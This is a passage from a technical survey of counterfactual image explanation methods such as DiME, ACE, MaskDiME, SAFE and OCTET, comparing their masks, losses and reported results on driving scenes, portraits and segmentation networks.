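where $x_t$ is the noisy image, $\epsilon(x_t)$ is the prediction with the network's own concepts, and $w$ sets how far to exaggerate the effect of the switches. Oueslati and colleagues chose $w=3$, which multiplies the difference by four. A mask limits the edit to places where the concept's probability is sensitive to the image, and everywhere else the method pulls the image back towards the original.

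When C-VCE added a smile, a separate classifier recognised the smile in 97.9% of the results, compared with 99.8% for L-DVCE, an earlier diffusion method guided by an external classifier. C-VCE changed the pixels less, with a mean absolute difference of 0.0156 against 0.0227. A face detector failed on 2.4% of C-VCE's images and 3.8% of L-DVCE's.

These figures show that the switches work, but they provide less information about any particular decision model. In OCTET, the gradients of a frozen decision model determine what changes. C-VCE builds its classifier into the generator and trains the two together, so the edit mainly reflects what that network has learned about smiles. Someone who wants to explain a different classifier can run that classifier on the edited portrait and see whether its output changes. This tests one hypothesis chosen in advance, but it doesn't search for the smallest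 change that would alter the classifier's decision.

The switches can also fail where a user most needs them, on combinations that are rare in the training data. Oueslati and colleagues tried to add beards to portraits of women. L-DVCE changed the classifier's output in 74.8% of cases, though often with visible artefacts. C-VCE did so in only 1.3%, because it suppressed the edit and left the faces largely unchanged. The difference between the two rates shows that C-VCE's failures came from its generator, since the classifier's output would have changed if a beard had been added. A user who saw only C-VCE's result might have drawn the wrong conclusion about the classifier.

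Oueslati and colleagues consider this behaviour a strength because the images stay consistent with the training data. It would be a serious drawback for testing a driving model, because an engineer would want to know the model's decision in scenes that are rare in street photographs, such as a pedestrian crossing in front of a car that has a green light.

A single switch can also change several features. When Oueslati and colleagues switched a portrait to "male", C-VCE kept the long hair, which some men in the data have, but removed the make-up. If the decision changed after that edit, a user wouldn't know which altered feature was responsible.

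The C-VCE paper tests the method only on faces and leaves more complex images to future work. Applying it to street scenes would require labelled concepts for training. Even then, a switch for "car ahead" would let the user add or remove a car but not set its position, so the user couldn't ask how close the car has to be before the model's output changes to "Stop".

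## Diffusion methods that edit only the regions the classifier responds to

STEEX and OCTET redraw an entire photograph to change one part of it, and this can lose details that the decision depends on. Diffusion methods can leave most of the photograph unchanged. They add noise to the photograph and then remove it step by step, using the decision model's gradient to guide the image towards the target decision. They can copy the original pixels back everywhere outside the region chosen for editing. The methods differ mainly in how they choose that region.

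### Guiding the removal of noise

The first step mixes the query image $x^q$ with random noise $\epsilon$:

$$x^q_t=\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,x^q+\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\epsilon$$

The number $\bar\alpha_t$ falls from 1 at step 0 to nearly 0 at the last step, so a small $t$ leaves the scene recognisable and a large $t$ destroys it. The diffusion model then works backwards. From the noisy image $x_t$ it predicts a mean $\mu$ and a variance $\Sigma$ for the slightly cleaner image $x_{t-1}$. Guidance shifts the mean against the gradient $g_t$ of a loss:

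$$x_{t-1}\sim\mathcal N\big(\mu(x_t)-\Sigma(x_t)\,g_t,\;\Sigma(x_t)\big)$$

If the loss includes the decision loss, each step moves the image slightly towards the target decision, while the diffusion model keeps it looking like a photograph.

The decision model was trained only on clean photographs, so its gradient on a noisy image is not very informative. Earlier work on guidance trained a classifier on noisy images, but an explanation has to use the decision model itself. *Diffusion Models for Counterfactual Explanations* (Jeanneret, Simon and Jurie, 2022) solved this with a method called DiME. Before each guided step, DiME runs unguided denoising to the end to get a clean image $\hat x_t$. It evaluates the loss on that image, uses the gradient for one guided step, and then starts a new unguided run from the result.

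Backpropagating through the whole inner run would take too much memory. Jeanneret and colleagues instead solve the noise formula for the clean image and treat the noise as fixed, which gives

$$g_t=\frac{1}{\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}}\,\nabla_{\hat x_t}L.$$

The inner runs make DiME slow. It uses a schedule of 200 steps and starts at step 60, so it takes 60 guided steps and $59+58+\dots+1=1{,}770$ inner ones. That makes 1,830 in total, consistent with the figure of about 1,800 that Oueslati and colleagues give. If the output hasn't changed by the end, DiME raises the weight on the decision loss from 8 to 10 and then to 15, repeating the whole process each time. An image that needs all three attempts therefore takes about 5,500 steps.

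On small portraits, DiME's counterfactuals for a smile classifier had an FID of 3.17, compared with 10.2 for STEEX. But DiME has no mask, and its edits often reach the background. DVCE, also from 2022, avoids DiME's inner runs by also using the gradient of a second classifier that resists adversarial noise, as Sobieski and colleagues describe. However, its edits partly reflect the second classifier.

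### Early ways to confine the edit

Jeanneret, Simon and Jurie (2023), in *Adversarial Counterfactual Visual Explanations*, started from an adversarial attack and placed the diffusion model in front of the decision model as a filter. The filter $F$ adds a little noise to an image and removes it again, which wipes out faint high-frequency patterns. Their method, ACE, searches for

$$\arg\min_{x'}\;L_{\text{decision}}\big(M(F(x')),\,y\big)+\lambda\,d(x',x^q),$$

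where $d$ is an L1 or L2 distance. Only changes that survive the filter can lower the decision loss. For street scenes the filter uses 5 of 100 diffusion steps, and the attack runs for 50 iterations.

ACE then compares the attacked picture with the query and turns the larger differences into a mask. It runs the denoising again, and at each step it replaces everything outside the mask with a noisy copy of the query, so the finished counterfactual is identical to the query in that area. The procedure takes about 500 denoising steps, and Jeanneret and colleagues measured it to be 3.6 times faster than DiME.

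The filter doesn't remove every adversarial effect. For the smile classifier, 99.97% of the attacked images changed the classifier's output after passing through a filter with the shortened diffusion schedule, compared with 93.4% when the filter used all the diffusion steps. Jeanneret and colleagues expected a drop because they had built the attack with the shortened schedule, but it means that about one flip in fifteen depended on details of the filter.

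The ACE paper also reports a check that needs no generator. ACE's counterfactuals suggested that a frown could make the age classifier label a face "old". In photographs of one person taken before and after frowning, the classifier's output switched. One person is weak evidence, but this kind of test avoids any doubt about generated images.

FastDiME, from *Fast Diffusion-Based Counterfactuals for Shortcut Removal and Generation* (2023), replaces DiME's inner runs with a one-step estimate of the clean image, so computation grows linearly rather than quadratically with the number of steps. Its mask selects the pixels that already differ most from the query. This is a questionable guide to what the classifier responds to, because pixels also change when the diffusion model redraws texture slightly differently, whether or not the decision depends on that texture.

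RCSB, the method from Sobieski and colleagues that edits only a painted region, can also choose the region automatically before editing. It scores pixels with Integrated Gradients, a saliency method that adds up gradients along a path of intermediate images. Keeping only the highest-scoring 5% of pixels gave scattered specks, so the method sums the scores within 16-by-16-pixel squares and keeps the highest-scoring squares. On a photograph of a squirrel, the resulting region covered its head.

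RCSB's generator learned from pairs of complete and partly masked images, so it starts from the masked photograph rather than pure noise. Everything outside the region stays sharp throughout, which gives the decision model usable context from the first step. RCSB also evaluates the decision model on a one-step estimate of the clean image, smooths its gradients over time, and divides them by the size of the first gradient. It can also start from a partly noised version of the original content, so the new content keeps some of the old structure.

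### MaskDiME step by step

*MaskDiME* (Guo, Christensen and colleagues, 2026) combines the one-step estimate with a mask that changes at every step. It reuses existing diffusion models and classifiers and needs no training of its own. It starts from the query with noise added up to step 60 and uses the query itself as the first clean image, so $\hat x_{60}=x^q$. Every later step has the same five parts.

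First, MaskDiME computes a joint loss on the current clean image:

$$L=\lambda_c\,L_{\text{decision}}\big(M(\hat x_t),y\big)+\lambda_p\,L_{\text{perc}}(\hat x_t,x^q)+\lambda_1\lVert\hat x_t-x^q\rVert_1$$

The perceptual term $L_{\text{perc}}$ compares network features of the two images, and the last term compares their pixels. The weights, taken from DiME, are $\lambda_p=30$, $\lambda_1=0.05$ and $\lambda_c=8$, 10 or 15. The guidance is DiME's gradient multiplied by a strength $s$, which Guo and colleagues set to 14 for street scenes after inspecting example images.

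Second, MaskDiME builds two masks from the decision loss alone. For each pixel, it takes the absolute gradient of that loss and averages it over the colour channels. The wide mask $A_t$ keeps the top $k$ of the pixels, and the narrow mask $B_t$ keeps the top $\rho k$, so $B_t$ lies inside $A_t$. It then expands both masks with a 5-by-5 window, which closes small gaps.

Third, it takes a guided denoising step inside the wide mask and restores the noisy query outside it:

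$$x_{t-1}=A_t\odot\mathcal N\big(\mu(x_t)-\Sigma(x_t)\,g_t,\;\Sigma(x_t)\big)+(1-A_t)\odot x^q_{t-1}$$

The symbol $\odot$ stands for multiplication pixel by pixel.

Fourth, it estimates the clean image in one step, by subtracting the noise $\epsilon_\theta$ that the diffusion model predicts:

$$\tilde x_{t-1}=\frac{x_{t-1}-\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_{t-1}}\;\epsilon_\theta(x_{t-1})}{\sqrt{\bar\alpha_{t-1}}}$$

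This estimate is the average of all the clean images that could have led to the noisy one, so it is blurry while much noise remains.

Fifth, it keeps the estimate only inside the narrow mask and fills in the rest from the photograph:

$$\hat x_{t-1}=B_t\odot\tilde x_{t-1}+(1-B_t)\odot x^q$$

The decision model therefore sees a sharp photograph with a small, possibly blurry patch, and the cycle starts again.

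Guo and colleagues introduced the narrow mask because, with a single mask, the guidance weakened over time. As the clean image approaches the target class, the decision loss flattens and its gradient shrinks, until the terms that keep the image close to the query dominate. The narrow mask restores more of the original pixels in the clean image, which keeps it further from the target class and the gradient larger.

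For driving scenes, $k$ is 10% and $\rho$ is 0.5. A 512 by 256 image has 131,072 pixels, so the wide mask covers about 13,100 and the narrow one about 6,550 before expansion. A distant traffic light of 6 by 15 pixels covers only 90. The mask always covers its fixed share of the image, even if the decision depends only on the light, and only the perceptual and pixel terms discourage edits to the rest of the masked area.

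No noise remains at step 0, the last step, so every pixel outside the final wide mask exactly matches the photograph. If a location drops out of the mask during the process, restoring the query there erases whatever the method had begun to draw.

An ablation on the smile classifier shows how much the masks contribute. "One-step" means the one-step estimate. COUT ranges from −1 to 1 and is high when a small part of the change is enough to move the classifier's output to the target class.

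| Version | Flip rate | FID | COUT |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiME | 97.2% | 3.17 | 0.53 |
| One-step, no mask, $s=1$ | 55.2% | 95.76 | −0.16 |
| One-step, no mask, $s=8$ | 100% | 15.94 | 0.96 |
| Fixed mask | 99.7% | 4.21 | 0.70 |
| Changing mask, same for both images | 100% | 0.71 | 0.81 |
| Changing masks, wide and narrow | 100% | 0.71 | 0.87 |

Stronger guidance restores the flip rate lost by using the one-step estimate, and the masks then repair most of the damage to realism. The narrow mask raises COUT only slightly. These results are for portraits, where a smile is always in about the same place.

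A changing mask isn't always better than a fixed region. On three pairs of similar animals from ImageNet, a collection of everyday photographs, RCSB had a lower FID than MaskDiME each time, for example 8.0 against 32.5 for turning sorrel horses into zebras. Guo and colleagues note that classifier gradients can be noisy when a model has many classes, which makes the masks less accurate.

### Results on driving scenes

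Jeanneret and colleagues tested ACE on BDD100K and BDD-OIA with STEEX's decision model. Guo and colleagues evaluated MaskDiME the same way and reused classifiers from earlier work, so MaskDiME probably explains the same model. They took the other methods' scores from earlier publications. One of those methods is TiME, which edits images with Stable Diffusion, a text-to-image model, and doesn't use the classifier's gradients.

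Similarity in the table is the cosine similarity between the query's features and the counterfactual's, both computed by a separate network, SimSiam. Split FID is the FID between counterfactuals made from one half of the photographs and the unedited other half, averaged over ten random splits.

| Images | Method | Flip rate | FID | Split FID | Similarity | COUT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BDD100K | STEEX | 99.5% | 58.8 | – | – | – |
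| BDD100K | TiME | 81.8% | 51.5 | 76.18 | 0.77 | 0.15 |
| BDD100K | DiME | 90.5% | 7.94 | 11.40 | 0.95 | 0.24 |
| BDD100K | ACE (L1) | 99.9% | 1.02 | 6.25 | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| BDD100K | ACE (L2) | 99.9% | 1.56 | 6.53 | 0.99 | 0.79 |
| BDD100K | MaskDiME | 100% | 3.19 | 7.85 | 0.99 | 0.85 |
| BDD-OIA | DiME | 91.7% | 13.70 | 26.06 | 0.93 | 0.32 |
| BDD-OIA | ACE (L1) | 99.9% | 2.09 | 22.13 | 1.00 | 0.74 |
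| BDD-OIA | ACE (L2) | 100% | 3.30 | 22.75 | 0.99 | 0.78 |
| BDD-OIA | MaskDiME | 100% | 5.43 | 23.38 | 0.99 | 0.80 |

The only two scores for STEEX come from its own paper, and neither comparison includes OCTET. DiME's scores come from the ACE experiments, where Jeanneret and colleagues had to retune it for street scenes and couldn't raise its flip rate above 90.5%.

ACE has the lowest FIDs and MaskDiME the highest COUT. The FIDs are hard to interpret because a method that returned the photograph unchanged would score a perfect 0. ACE and MaskDiME copy most pixels from the photograph, whereas STEEX's score of 58.8 consists almost entirely of reconstruction error. The large gap between STEEX's FID and theirs is evidence that masked diffusion preserves the photograph better, but it is little evidence about whether the edited part is more realistic or explains more.

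Jeanneret and colleagues introduced the split FID to reduce this bias, and it narrows the differences between methods. On BDD-OIA, DiME's FID is more than six times ACE's, but its split FID is only 18% higher. Computing the split FID of unedited photographs would show how much of the remaining 22 points comes from comparing two different sets of scenes.

A low FID can also mean that an edit is hard to see. Guo and colleagues show driving examples in which MaskDiME changes the colour of traffic lights more clearly than ACE does. If that holds in general, MaskDiME's somewhat higher FID may be acceptable in exchange for an explanation that people can read, but selected examples aren't enough to show that it does.

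Scores from different papers are even harder to compare. Qiao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Counterfactual Visual Explanation via Causally-Guided Adversarial Steering*, also tested DiME and ACE on BDD-OIA, using pretrained weights from earlier work. DiME's flip rate was 60.5%, compared with 91.7% in the earlier results, and its FID was 62.3, compared with 13.70. ACE's flip rate was again 99.9%, but its split FID was 91.70, about four times the earlier value. Different settings or fewer images could explain these differences, since FID tends to rise when there are fewer images. Whatever the cause, comparing a new method's FID with one from another paper reveals little.

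Run time has the same problem. Guo and colleagues timed the methods on 1,000 portraits and found MaskDiME over 30 times faster than DiME and 2.5 times faster than FastDiME, which implies that FastDiME is roughly 12 times faster than DiME. ACE and RCSB were slower than MaskDiME and needed about ten times as much memory. But in *Visual Disentangled Diffusion Autoencoders*, Bender and Morik (2026) measured about 1.25 portraits per second for FastDiME and 0.01 for DiME, making FastDiME around 125 times faster. They used the largest batch that fitted in memory, which may favour the method that uses less memory per image. Street images at 512 by 256 pixels have eight times as many pixels as the small portraits, so neither set of timings applies directly to them.

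### Whether the flips are meaningful

A 100% flip rate would be less impressive if some flips were adversarial. To test for this, Bender and Morik trained a second classifier from scratch to imitate the first. They counted a counterfactual as successful only if both classifiers put it in the target class, since a pattern that exploits one network's weights should seldom fool the other.

For a classifier of blond hair, only 20.0% of DiME's counterfactuals, 26.5% of ACE's and 12.0% of FastDiME's passed the test. On synthetic images of a small square on a background, ACE's rate was 0%. The test may be too strict, because the imitation can differ from the original on the unusual images that a counterfactual search produces. Still, another method, SCE, reached 92.0% on blond hair. Bender and Morik didn't use driving scenes or MaskDiME, but their results are a good reason to repeat the test with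 MaskDiME on driving scenes before trusting a perfect flip rate.

Some counterfactuals flip the classifier's decision by changing spurious features, which go with a label without causing it. Qiao and colleagues discourage this with CECAS, which extends ACE with a penalty on changes to those features. An auxiliary network separates causal from spurious features inside the decision model's representation. On portraits, the flip rate fell as the penalty grew, and Qiao and colleagues conclude that many of the flips at lower penalties had relied on spurious features.

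For someone checking a driving model, that conclusion is an argument against the penalty. They consider a change to a traffic sign's content, for example, more informative than a change to its shape. But if the model responds to the shape, an engineer needs to see that. A method that holds spurious features fixed would tend to hide faults like the response to red gleams on facades.

### Steering a GAN with a saliency map

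Samadi and colleagues had already used the decision model's gradients to confine edits in SAFE (2023), but with a GAN instead of a diffusion model. SAFE computes a saliency map $s$ with Grad-CAM, which uses gradients at a late layer of the decision model to mark the regions that raise its output. A generator takes the photograph, the map and the target decision, and produces the altered image $x'$. During training, it must also reconstruct the original photograph from $x'$, which discourages unnecessary changes. The discriminator learns to recognise generated images and to predict the decision for each image.

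The saliency map enters through one additional loss:

$$L_{\text{fuse}}=\big\lVert(x^q-x')\odot(1-s)\big\rVert_1$$

The penalty applies fully to changes where the map is 0 and not at all where it is 1. Unlike MaskDiME's masks, it still lets the generator alter any pixel. Once trained, SAFE needs one pass per photograph and no search, but it must be retrained for each new decision model.

Samadi and colleagues tested SAFE on BDD100K images of 256 by 128 pixels, with a ResNet50 as the decision model. SAFE changed the decision in 93.8% of cases, compared with 56.4% and 55.1% for two comparable GANs without the saliency map. The map seems to help the generator find changes that affect the decision. It did not consistently make the images more realistic, since SAFE's FID was 28.45 and the GANs' were 19.31 and 28.90.

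When Samadi and colleagues raised the weight on the saliency loss from 1 to 5, the result moved further from the query on most of their measures, although they write that a higher weight brings it closer. The average pixel change grew from 0.021 to 0.026 and LPIPS from 0.204 to 0.225. Only the measure of sparsity improved, and only slightly, from 0.413 to 0.409.

Samadi and colleagues also report that SAFE roughly halves the FID and LPIPS of STEEX and OCTET, but this comparison can't support a ranking. The STEEX and OCTET experiments used a different decision model and images with four times as many pixels. Samadi and colleagues also list an FID of 61.35 for STEEX, but Jacob and colleagues published 58.8.

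In one of SAFE's examples, the decision changes from "Stop" to "Go" after a pedestrian and a yellow vehicle fade and a street sign becomes a green traffic light. Samadi and colleagues infer from such examples that the decision model has learned to focus on relevant features. But the loss pushed the edits into the salient regions, so their location isn't independent evidence of what the model relies on. The same caution applies to MaskDiME. Guo and colleagues show that its edits agree with a saliency map, but this is almost inevitable because gradients also define the masks.

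### What a pixel mask cannot express

Masked diffusion has several advantages over OCTET on a single photograph. It needs no inversion, so the search starts from the photograph itself instead of a reconstruction that may already have changed the classifier's decision. Lane lines and brake lights outside the mask stay exactly the same, so a viewer can find the changed pixels by subtracting the images. The diffusion model needs no annotated layouts, and one model can be used with many classifiers. Jeanneret and colleagues trained theirs on 10,000 BDD100K images.

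Choosing regions by the decision model's gradient can also find factors that an object representation leaves out. For example, a reflection on a wet road or a patch of glare has no blob of its own, but the gradient on its pixels may be large.

MaskDiME's mask selects pixels rather than objects, so it can cover the rear of one car, a strip of road and part of a kerb. It's then unclear which of them the explanation is about. With RCSB, users can avoid this by supplying the outline of one car as the region. They can then test whether the car's appearance affects the classifier's output, and perhaps whether its presence does, if the diffusion model fills the outline with road.

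Changes in distance are harder to test. To find out whether the model would output "Stop" if the car were five metres closer, the user would need a region that covers both the car and the larger area it would occupy. The diffusion model could fill that region with a closer car, but the objective does not require the same car, or any car at all. Brighter brake lights might flip the decision with a smaller change to the pixels, which the perceptual and pixel terms would penalise less. Starting from a partly noised photograph also makes a change in distance less likely, because the coarse layout survives the noise. With OCTET, the user can let only the blob's spatial parameters vary and read the displacement from two coordinates.

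Gradient masks can also miss places where adding an object would change the decision. The gradient at a pixel measures the effect of a tiny change in its colour. On an empty stretch of road, this may be close to zero even if a whole car there would change the decision. The mask would then exclude that spot, and the diffusion model could not draw a car there. OCTET has a similar problem with nearly invisible blobs, but its users can select such a blob and start it at a visible size.

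Some of the 2026 driving studies already use diffusion editors on whole objects, but without the driving model's gradient. A method could combine the two by cutting out a car, pasting it at a position that the search controls, and using masked diffusion only to repair the road behind it and the shadow beneath it. The search could then use the gradient to adjust the position directly, as OCTET does, and leave the rest of the photograph intact. The repaired road would still need checking, because the repair, rather than the car, might change the model's decision.

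## From classifiers to segmentation models

The searches described so far all target one decision about a whole image. A segmentation network makes a separate decision for every pixel, such as labelling it road, car or sky. Zemni and colleagues note that driving systems usually combine several networks for different subtasks, and that earlier counterfactual methods had explained only classifiers. So they tried OCTET on a network that marks where a car may drive.

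### A whole mask as the target

A user might want to know why the network counts the lane on the left as driveable. To find out, the user relabels that lane as background in the network's segmentation of the photograph. This edited segmentation is the target mask, and the search looks for a slightly different street for which the network outputs this mask. Only the decision loss changes from the classifier version, while the generator, the distance loss and the search over blobs stay the same.

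Zemni and colleagues say only that they use "an image segmentation loss". The standard one is pixelwise cross-entropy, which computes a classifier's usual loss at each pixel and averages the results:

$$L_{\text{decision}}=-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log p_i(y_i)$$

Here $N$ is the number of pixels, $y_i$ is the target mask's label for pixel $i$, and $p_i(y_i)$ is the probability the network assigns to that label at that pixel.

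A 512 by 256 image has 131,072 pixels, so relabelling 2% of the mask affects about 2,600 of them. Suppose the network assigns a probability of 0.99 to its own label at every pixel and 0.01 to each new label. The relabelled pixels then contribute 0.092 to the loss and the other 98% contribute 0.010, so the relabelled pixels provide most of the initial pressure to change the image.

The loss on the other pixels discourages changes to the rest of the segmentation. If an edit corrects all the relabelled pixels but makes the network equally wrong on 2,600 pixels elsewhere, the total loss stays the same. Darkening the whole street until the network no longer recognises any lane would usually raise the loss, while a change that affects only the left lane lowers it. A classifier's decision loss lacks this safeguard because any change to the scene that flips the one output satisfies it.

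The average also makes the right penalty weight $\lambda$ depend on the size of the relabelled region. In the example, raising the network's raw score for the new label at all 2,600 pixels together lowers the loss at a rate of about 0.02, compared with 0.99 for a classifier that gives its target class a probability of 0.01. OCTET's L1 penalty keeps a latent number at its original value unless changing it lowers the loss at a rate above $\lambda$, so a weight that suits a classifier could be about fifty times too high here. A target that only trims the edge of a lane would need an even lower weight.

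One remedy is to average separately over the relabelled pixels $R$ and the unchanged pixels $U$:

$$L_{\text{decision}}=-\frac{1}{|R|}\sum_{i\in R}\log p_i(y_i)\;-\;\frac{\beta}{|U|}\sum_{i\in U}\log p_i(y_i)$$

For a 2% edit, the plain average is equivalent to $\beta=49$, apart from the overall scale. A lower $\beta$ makes it easier to change the chosen lane but lets more unrelated labels change with it.

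Segmentation also needs a different measure of success. Before the search begins, the network's output for the photograph already agrees with the target mask on 98% of pixels, so a search that changed nothing would still score 98% on overall accuracy. It is more informative to report both the share of relabelled pixels that take their new label and the share of other pixels that keep their old one.

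Reconstruction error can also misdirect the search. Zemni and colleagues make the target mask by editing the network's output on the photograph, but the search starts from the reconstruction. If reconstruction alone changed the labels of 3% of the pixels, the search would have more labels to restore than the user asked to change, and it might repaint a kerb unrelated to the user's question. They report how often reconstruction preserves a classifier's decision, but not how much of a segmentation it preserves. Users could avoid the problem by editing the reconstruction's segmentation instead, provided that it matches the photograph's segmentation around the lane in question.

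### The driveable-area experiment

Zemni and colleagues explain a DeepLabV3 network, the same type that STEEX uses to infer semantic layouts. They trained it on BDD100K to divide an image into the primary lane, the secondary lanes beside it and the background. Neighbouring lanes often have the same asphalt, so the network needs other cues, such as markings, vehicles and position, to tell them apart.

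Zemni and colleagues edited the predicted masks by hand. Some edits added or removed a whole region, while others slightly cropped or extended one. In response, the search changed road markings and moved vehicles. The researchers conclude from the resulting images that the network treats a lane behind broken white lines as driveable but not one behind a double yellow line, especially if the lane is also hatched. When a car stands in a driveable lane, the network can exclude the part the car occupies and keep the rest.

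These responses are mostly what a driver would want. In the United States, where BDD100K's videos come from, yellow lines separate opposing traffic, so a lane behind a double yellow line is normally off-limits. The experiment therefore suggests that the network has learned some of the right cues, but it doesn't reveal a fault like the classifier's response to red gleams on facades.

A line only a few pixels wide can evidently determine the label of the entire lane behind it. However, broken white and double yellow lines differ in colour, continuity and number, and the network may respond to only one of these differences. A user could test these differences separately by painting a single solid white line, a single solid yellow line and a double white line in the same place and running the network on each image. Testing the claim that hatching strengthens the effect would require a similar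 comparison of the same line with and without hatching behind it.

The evidence is a handful of images. Zemni and colleagues report no success rate, FID or LPIPS for this experiment, so it's unclear how often the search can produce a requested mask. A success rate matters more here than for a yes-or-no classifier, because the search has to change thousands of labels together while keeping the others the same. Zemni and colleagues also draw more general conclusions about the network than the images support. Adding a double yellow line to several hundred photographs and measuring how much of the lane behind it the network still labels drivable would test the rule directly, much as *GIFT* tested candidate rules for classifiers.

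To look for faults, the user has to let different parts of the scene change. The user could ask for a closed lane while freezing every blob that draws road or vehicles, so that only the sky, buildings and trees can change. If a brighter sky then makes the network predict a closed lane, the network depends on something that shouldn't matter. Testing whether worn asphalt has the same effect would be harder with OCTET, because its road blobs draw both the surface and the markings, so the search could add another line instead.

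### When the target contradicts the new scene

A target mask describes where things should be in the segmentation, but the search can move the things themselves, so the two can conflict. Suppose a car covers 2,000 pixels of the primary lane, and the network labels those pixels as background. The user relabels them as primary lane to find out what would make the network extend the lane that far. The obvious solution is to move the car into the lane on the left.

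The car now covers about 2,000 pixels of the secondary lane, and the network correctly labels them as background. The target mask still labels them as secondary lane, because the user drew it for the old scene. The decision loss therefore penalises the network's correct response, which roughly cancels the benefit of clearing the primary lane. The search achieves a lower loss if it deletes the car or moves it onto a pavement that was already background.

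A fixed target mask thus favours some explanations over others for reasons unrelated to the segmentation network. A user who sees the car disappear may conclude that moving it aside would not have been enough. To reduce this bias, the search could exclude from the loss any pixels that a moved object newly covers. OCTET could estimate which pixels these are from the opacity of the object's blob. The network could then give those pixels any label, so the user would have to check them separately.

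The opposite conflict can also occur. If the user asks for part of an empty lane to become background, the search can do this by adding a car there. The correct mask then changes too, so the new output only shows that the network recognises cars as obstacles. But if adding a shadow makes the network label that area as background, the correct mask stays the same and the counterfactual exposes an error. To interpret the result, a user therefore needs to compare three masks: the target, the network's output and the correct segmentation of the altered street. OCTET supplies the first two, and a person has to judge the third.

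Some target masks are impossible to satisfy. A user might draw a square patch of driveable lane in the sky, or give a lane an outline that no combination of markings and vehicles could produce. The optimiser will still return its best compromise, and the user can't tell from the failure alone whether the network's prediction is hard to change or the mask was unreasonable.

Researchers in medical imaging have run into the same difficulty. *Segmentor-Guided Counterfactual Fine-Tuning for Locally Coherent and Targeted Image Synthesis* (2025) calls drawing plausible label maps by hand "tedious and challenging". Its method, Seg-CFT, takes a quantity for each anatomical structure as input instead of an outline. A pretrained segmentation network labels each generated image, and training adjusts the generator until the quantity measured from those labels matches the input. The segmentation network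 only helps to train the generator and is not the model being explained.

A user of OCTET could borrow the idea by asking for a change in area. If $a$ is the share of the image that the secondary lanes should occupy, the decision loss could be

$$L_{\text{decision}}=\left(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}p_i(\text{secondary lane})-a\right)^2.$$

The search could then determine where the lane shrinks and what shape remains, so the user wouldn't have to invent a plausible outline. But the loss would no longer penalize changes to labels elsewhere, and it couldn't distinguish closing the left lane from closing the right one. Restricting the sum to one side of the image would solve only the second problem.

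### Counterfactual images that make or test masks

Counterfactual images can also be used to produce segmentation masks, rather than to explain a segmentation network. *COIN* (2024), by Shvetsov, Ariva and colleagues, starts with a classifier that labels a medical scan as normal or abnormal. A generator alters each abnormal scan until the classifier labels it normal, and the difference between the two scans serves as a rough mask of the tumour. Radiologists don't have to mark every pixel of the training data, because the generator learns from the classifier's outputs.

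COIN adapts a method by Singla and colleagues that, like Progressive Exaggeration, divides the classifier's output range into ten bins. COIN keeps only one option, removing the abnormality. Its generator doesn't redraw the scan but outputs a map $g(x^q)$ of changes to add to it:

$$x'=x^q+g(x^q),\qquad \text{mask}=|x'-x^q|=|g(x^q)|$$

The mask is the size of the generator's output at each pixel. During training, one loss term pushes the classifier's output towards "normal" and another rewards realistic scans. A third penalises changes to the original scan, and a fourth penalises abrupt differences between neighbouring pixels so that the changes form smooth patches.

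Shvetsov and colleagues criticise methods that redraw the whole image, including OCTET, for introducing artefacts. The criticism is fair, given OCTET's reconstruction errors. But COIN's generator only has to fill in a tumour, and a map of pixel changes works well for that. The same kind of map could erase a car and paint another one elsewhere, but it would give users no coordinates to adjust.

The hospital data for COIN include 291 scans with kidney tumours and 300 without, with pixel labels from five radiologists. Shvetsov and colleagues report that COIN's masks were much better than those from three saliency methods and from Singla and colleagues' method. The labels give an independent check on where the changes fall, which the driving experiments lack. However, a faithful counterfactual can produce a poor mask. If a classifier relied on only the edge of a tumour, for example, the counterfactual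 might alter only the edge. *Promptable Counterfactual Diffusion Model for Unified Brain Tumor Segmentation and Generation* (2024) also uses the difference between two images as a preliminary mask, then refines it.

*CF-Seg* (Mehta et al., 2025) uses counterfactuals to help an existing segmentation network outline the anatomy in chest X-rays. It generates a version of the X-ray without the disease, then runs the unchanged network on that version. Any improvement would suggest that signs of disease had been interfering with the segmentation, but the method aims to produce better outlines, not to identify which signs are responsible.

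*From Pixels to Concepts* (Liang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to explaining segmentation networks, but it tests them with edits that people chose in advance. It studies networks such as SAM3, which take a text prompt like "teddy bear" and return a mask of the matching object. Liang, Wang and colleagues altered photographs to suggest the wrong object while keeping the original object's location and outline. Their benchmark, CAFE, contains 2,146 samples, which three people checked.

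| What the edit changes | Samples | Example | Valid prompt | Misleading prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surface pattern | 1,111 | A suitcase painted like a giraffe | "suitcase" | "giraffe" |
| Surroundings | 593 | A teddy bear in a snowy scene | "teddy bear" | "polar bear" |
| Material | 442 | An airplane shape made of cloud | "cloud" | "real airplane" |

For each image, the network should find the object given the valid prompt and return no high-confidence mask given the misleading one. Liang and colleagues measure how well it locates the object by dividing the overlap between the predicted and correct masks by their combined area. They found that networks often produced accurate masks for misleading prompts. SAM3, for instance, confidently outlined the teddy bear in the snow when the prompt was "polar bear".

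This matters for counterfactual searches because a mask can have a perfect outline even when the network has misidentified the object. For networks that take prompts, a decision loss that only compares outlines would not reflect this error, so the loss should also include the network's confidence that the requested object is present.

CAFE avoids the conflict between the target and the new scene by keeping the correct mask fixed. But because its edits are chosen in advance, the benchmark can't find the smallest change that misleads a network. Showing that the snow caused the error also requires a comparison with the unedited photograph, because SAM3 might match the teddy bear to the prompt "polar bear" against any background.

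### Detectors and planners

Much of the work on counterfactual images still concerns classifiers. In *Towards Desiderata-Driven Design of Visual Counterfactual Explainers*, Bender, Herrmann and colleagues (2025) present counterfactual explainers as a way to make image classifiers more transparent, and they developed the SCE method for that purpose. *Diffusion Counterfactuals for Image Regressors* (2025) extends diffusion-based counterfactuals to networks that output a number instead of a class.

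Researchers have also generated counterfactuals for networks that segment three-dimensional point clouds, such as those recorded by a car's laser scanner. In *Explaining 3D Semantic Segmentation Through Generative AI-Based Counterfactuals*, Rozajac, Lukač and colleagues (2025) search among the latent codes of an autoencoder instead of shifting individual points. The counterfactuals looked realistic and needed little change in shape when the original and target classes were related, but were less plausible for unrelated classes. Rozajac and colleagues mention autonomous driving as a motivation, but they tested the method on single objects from the ShapeNet collection and did not address the problems of a crowded street.

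Object detectors raise a different difficulty, because they output a list of boxes whose length can change. The survey *Explaining What Machines See* (2025) covers many saliency methods for detectors, including several adaptations of Grad-CAM. A counterfactual search would need a loss for a question such as "What would make the detector miss this car?" If $J$ is the set of candidate boxes that overlap the car and $s_j$ is the detector's confidence in box $j$, one possible loss is

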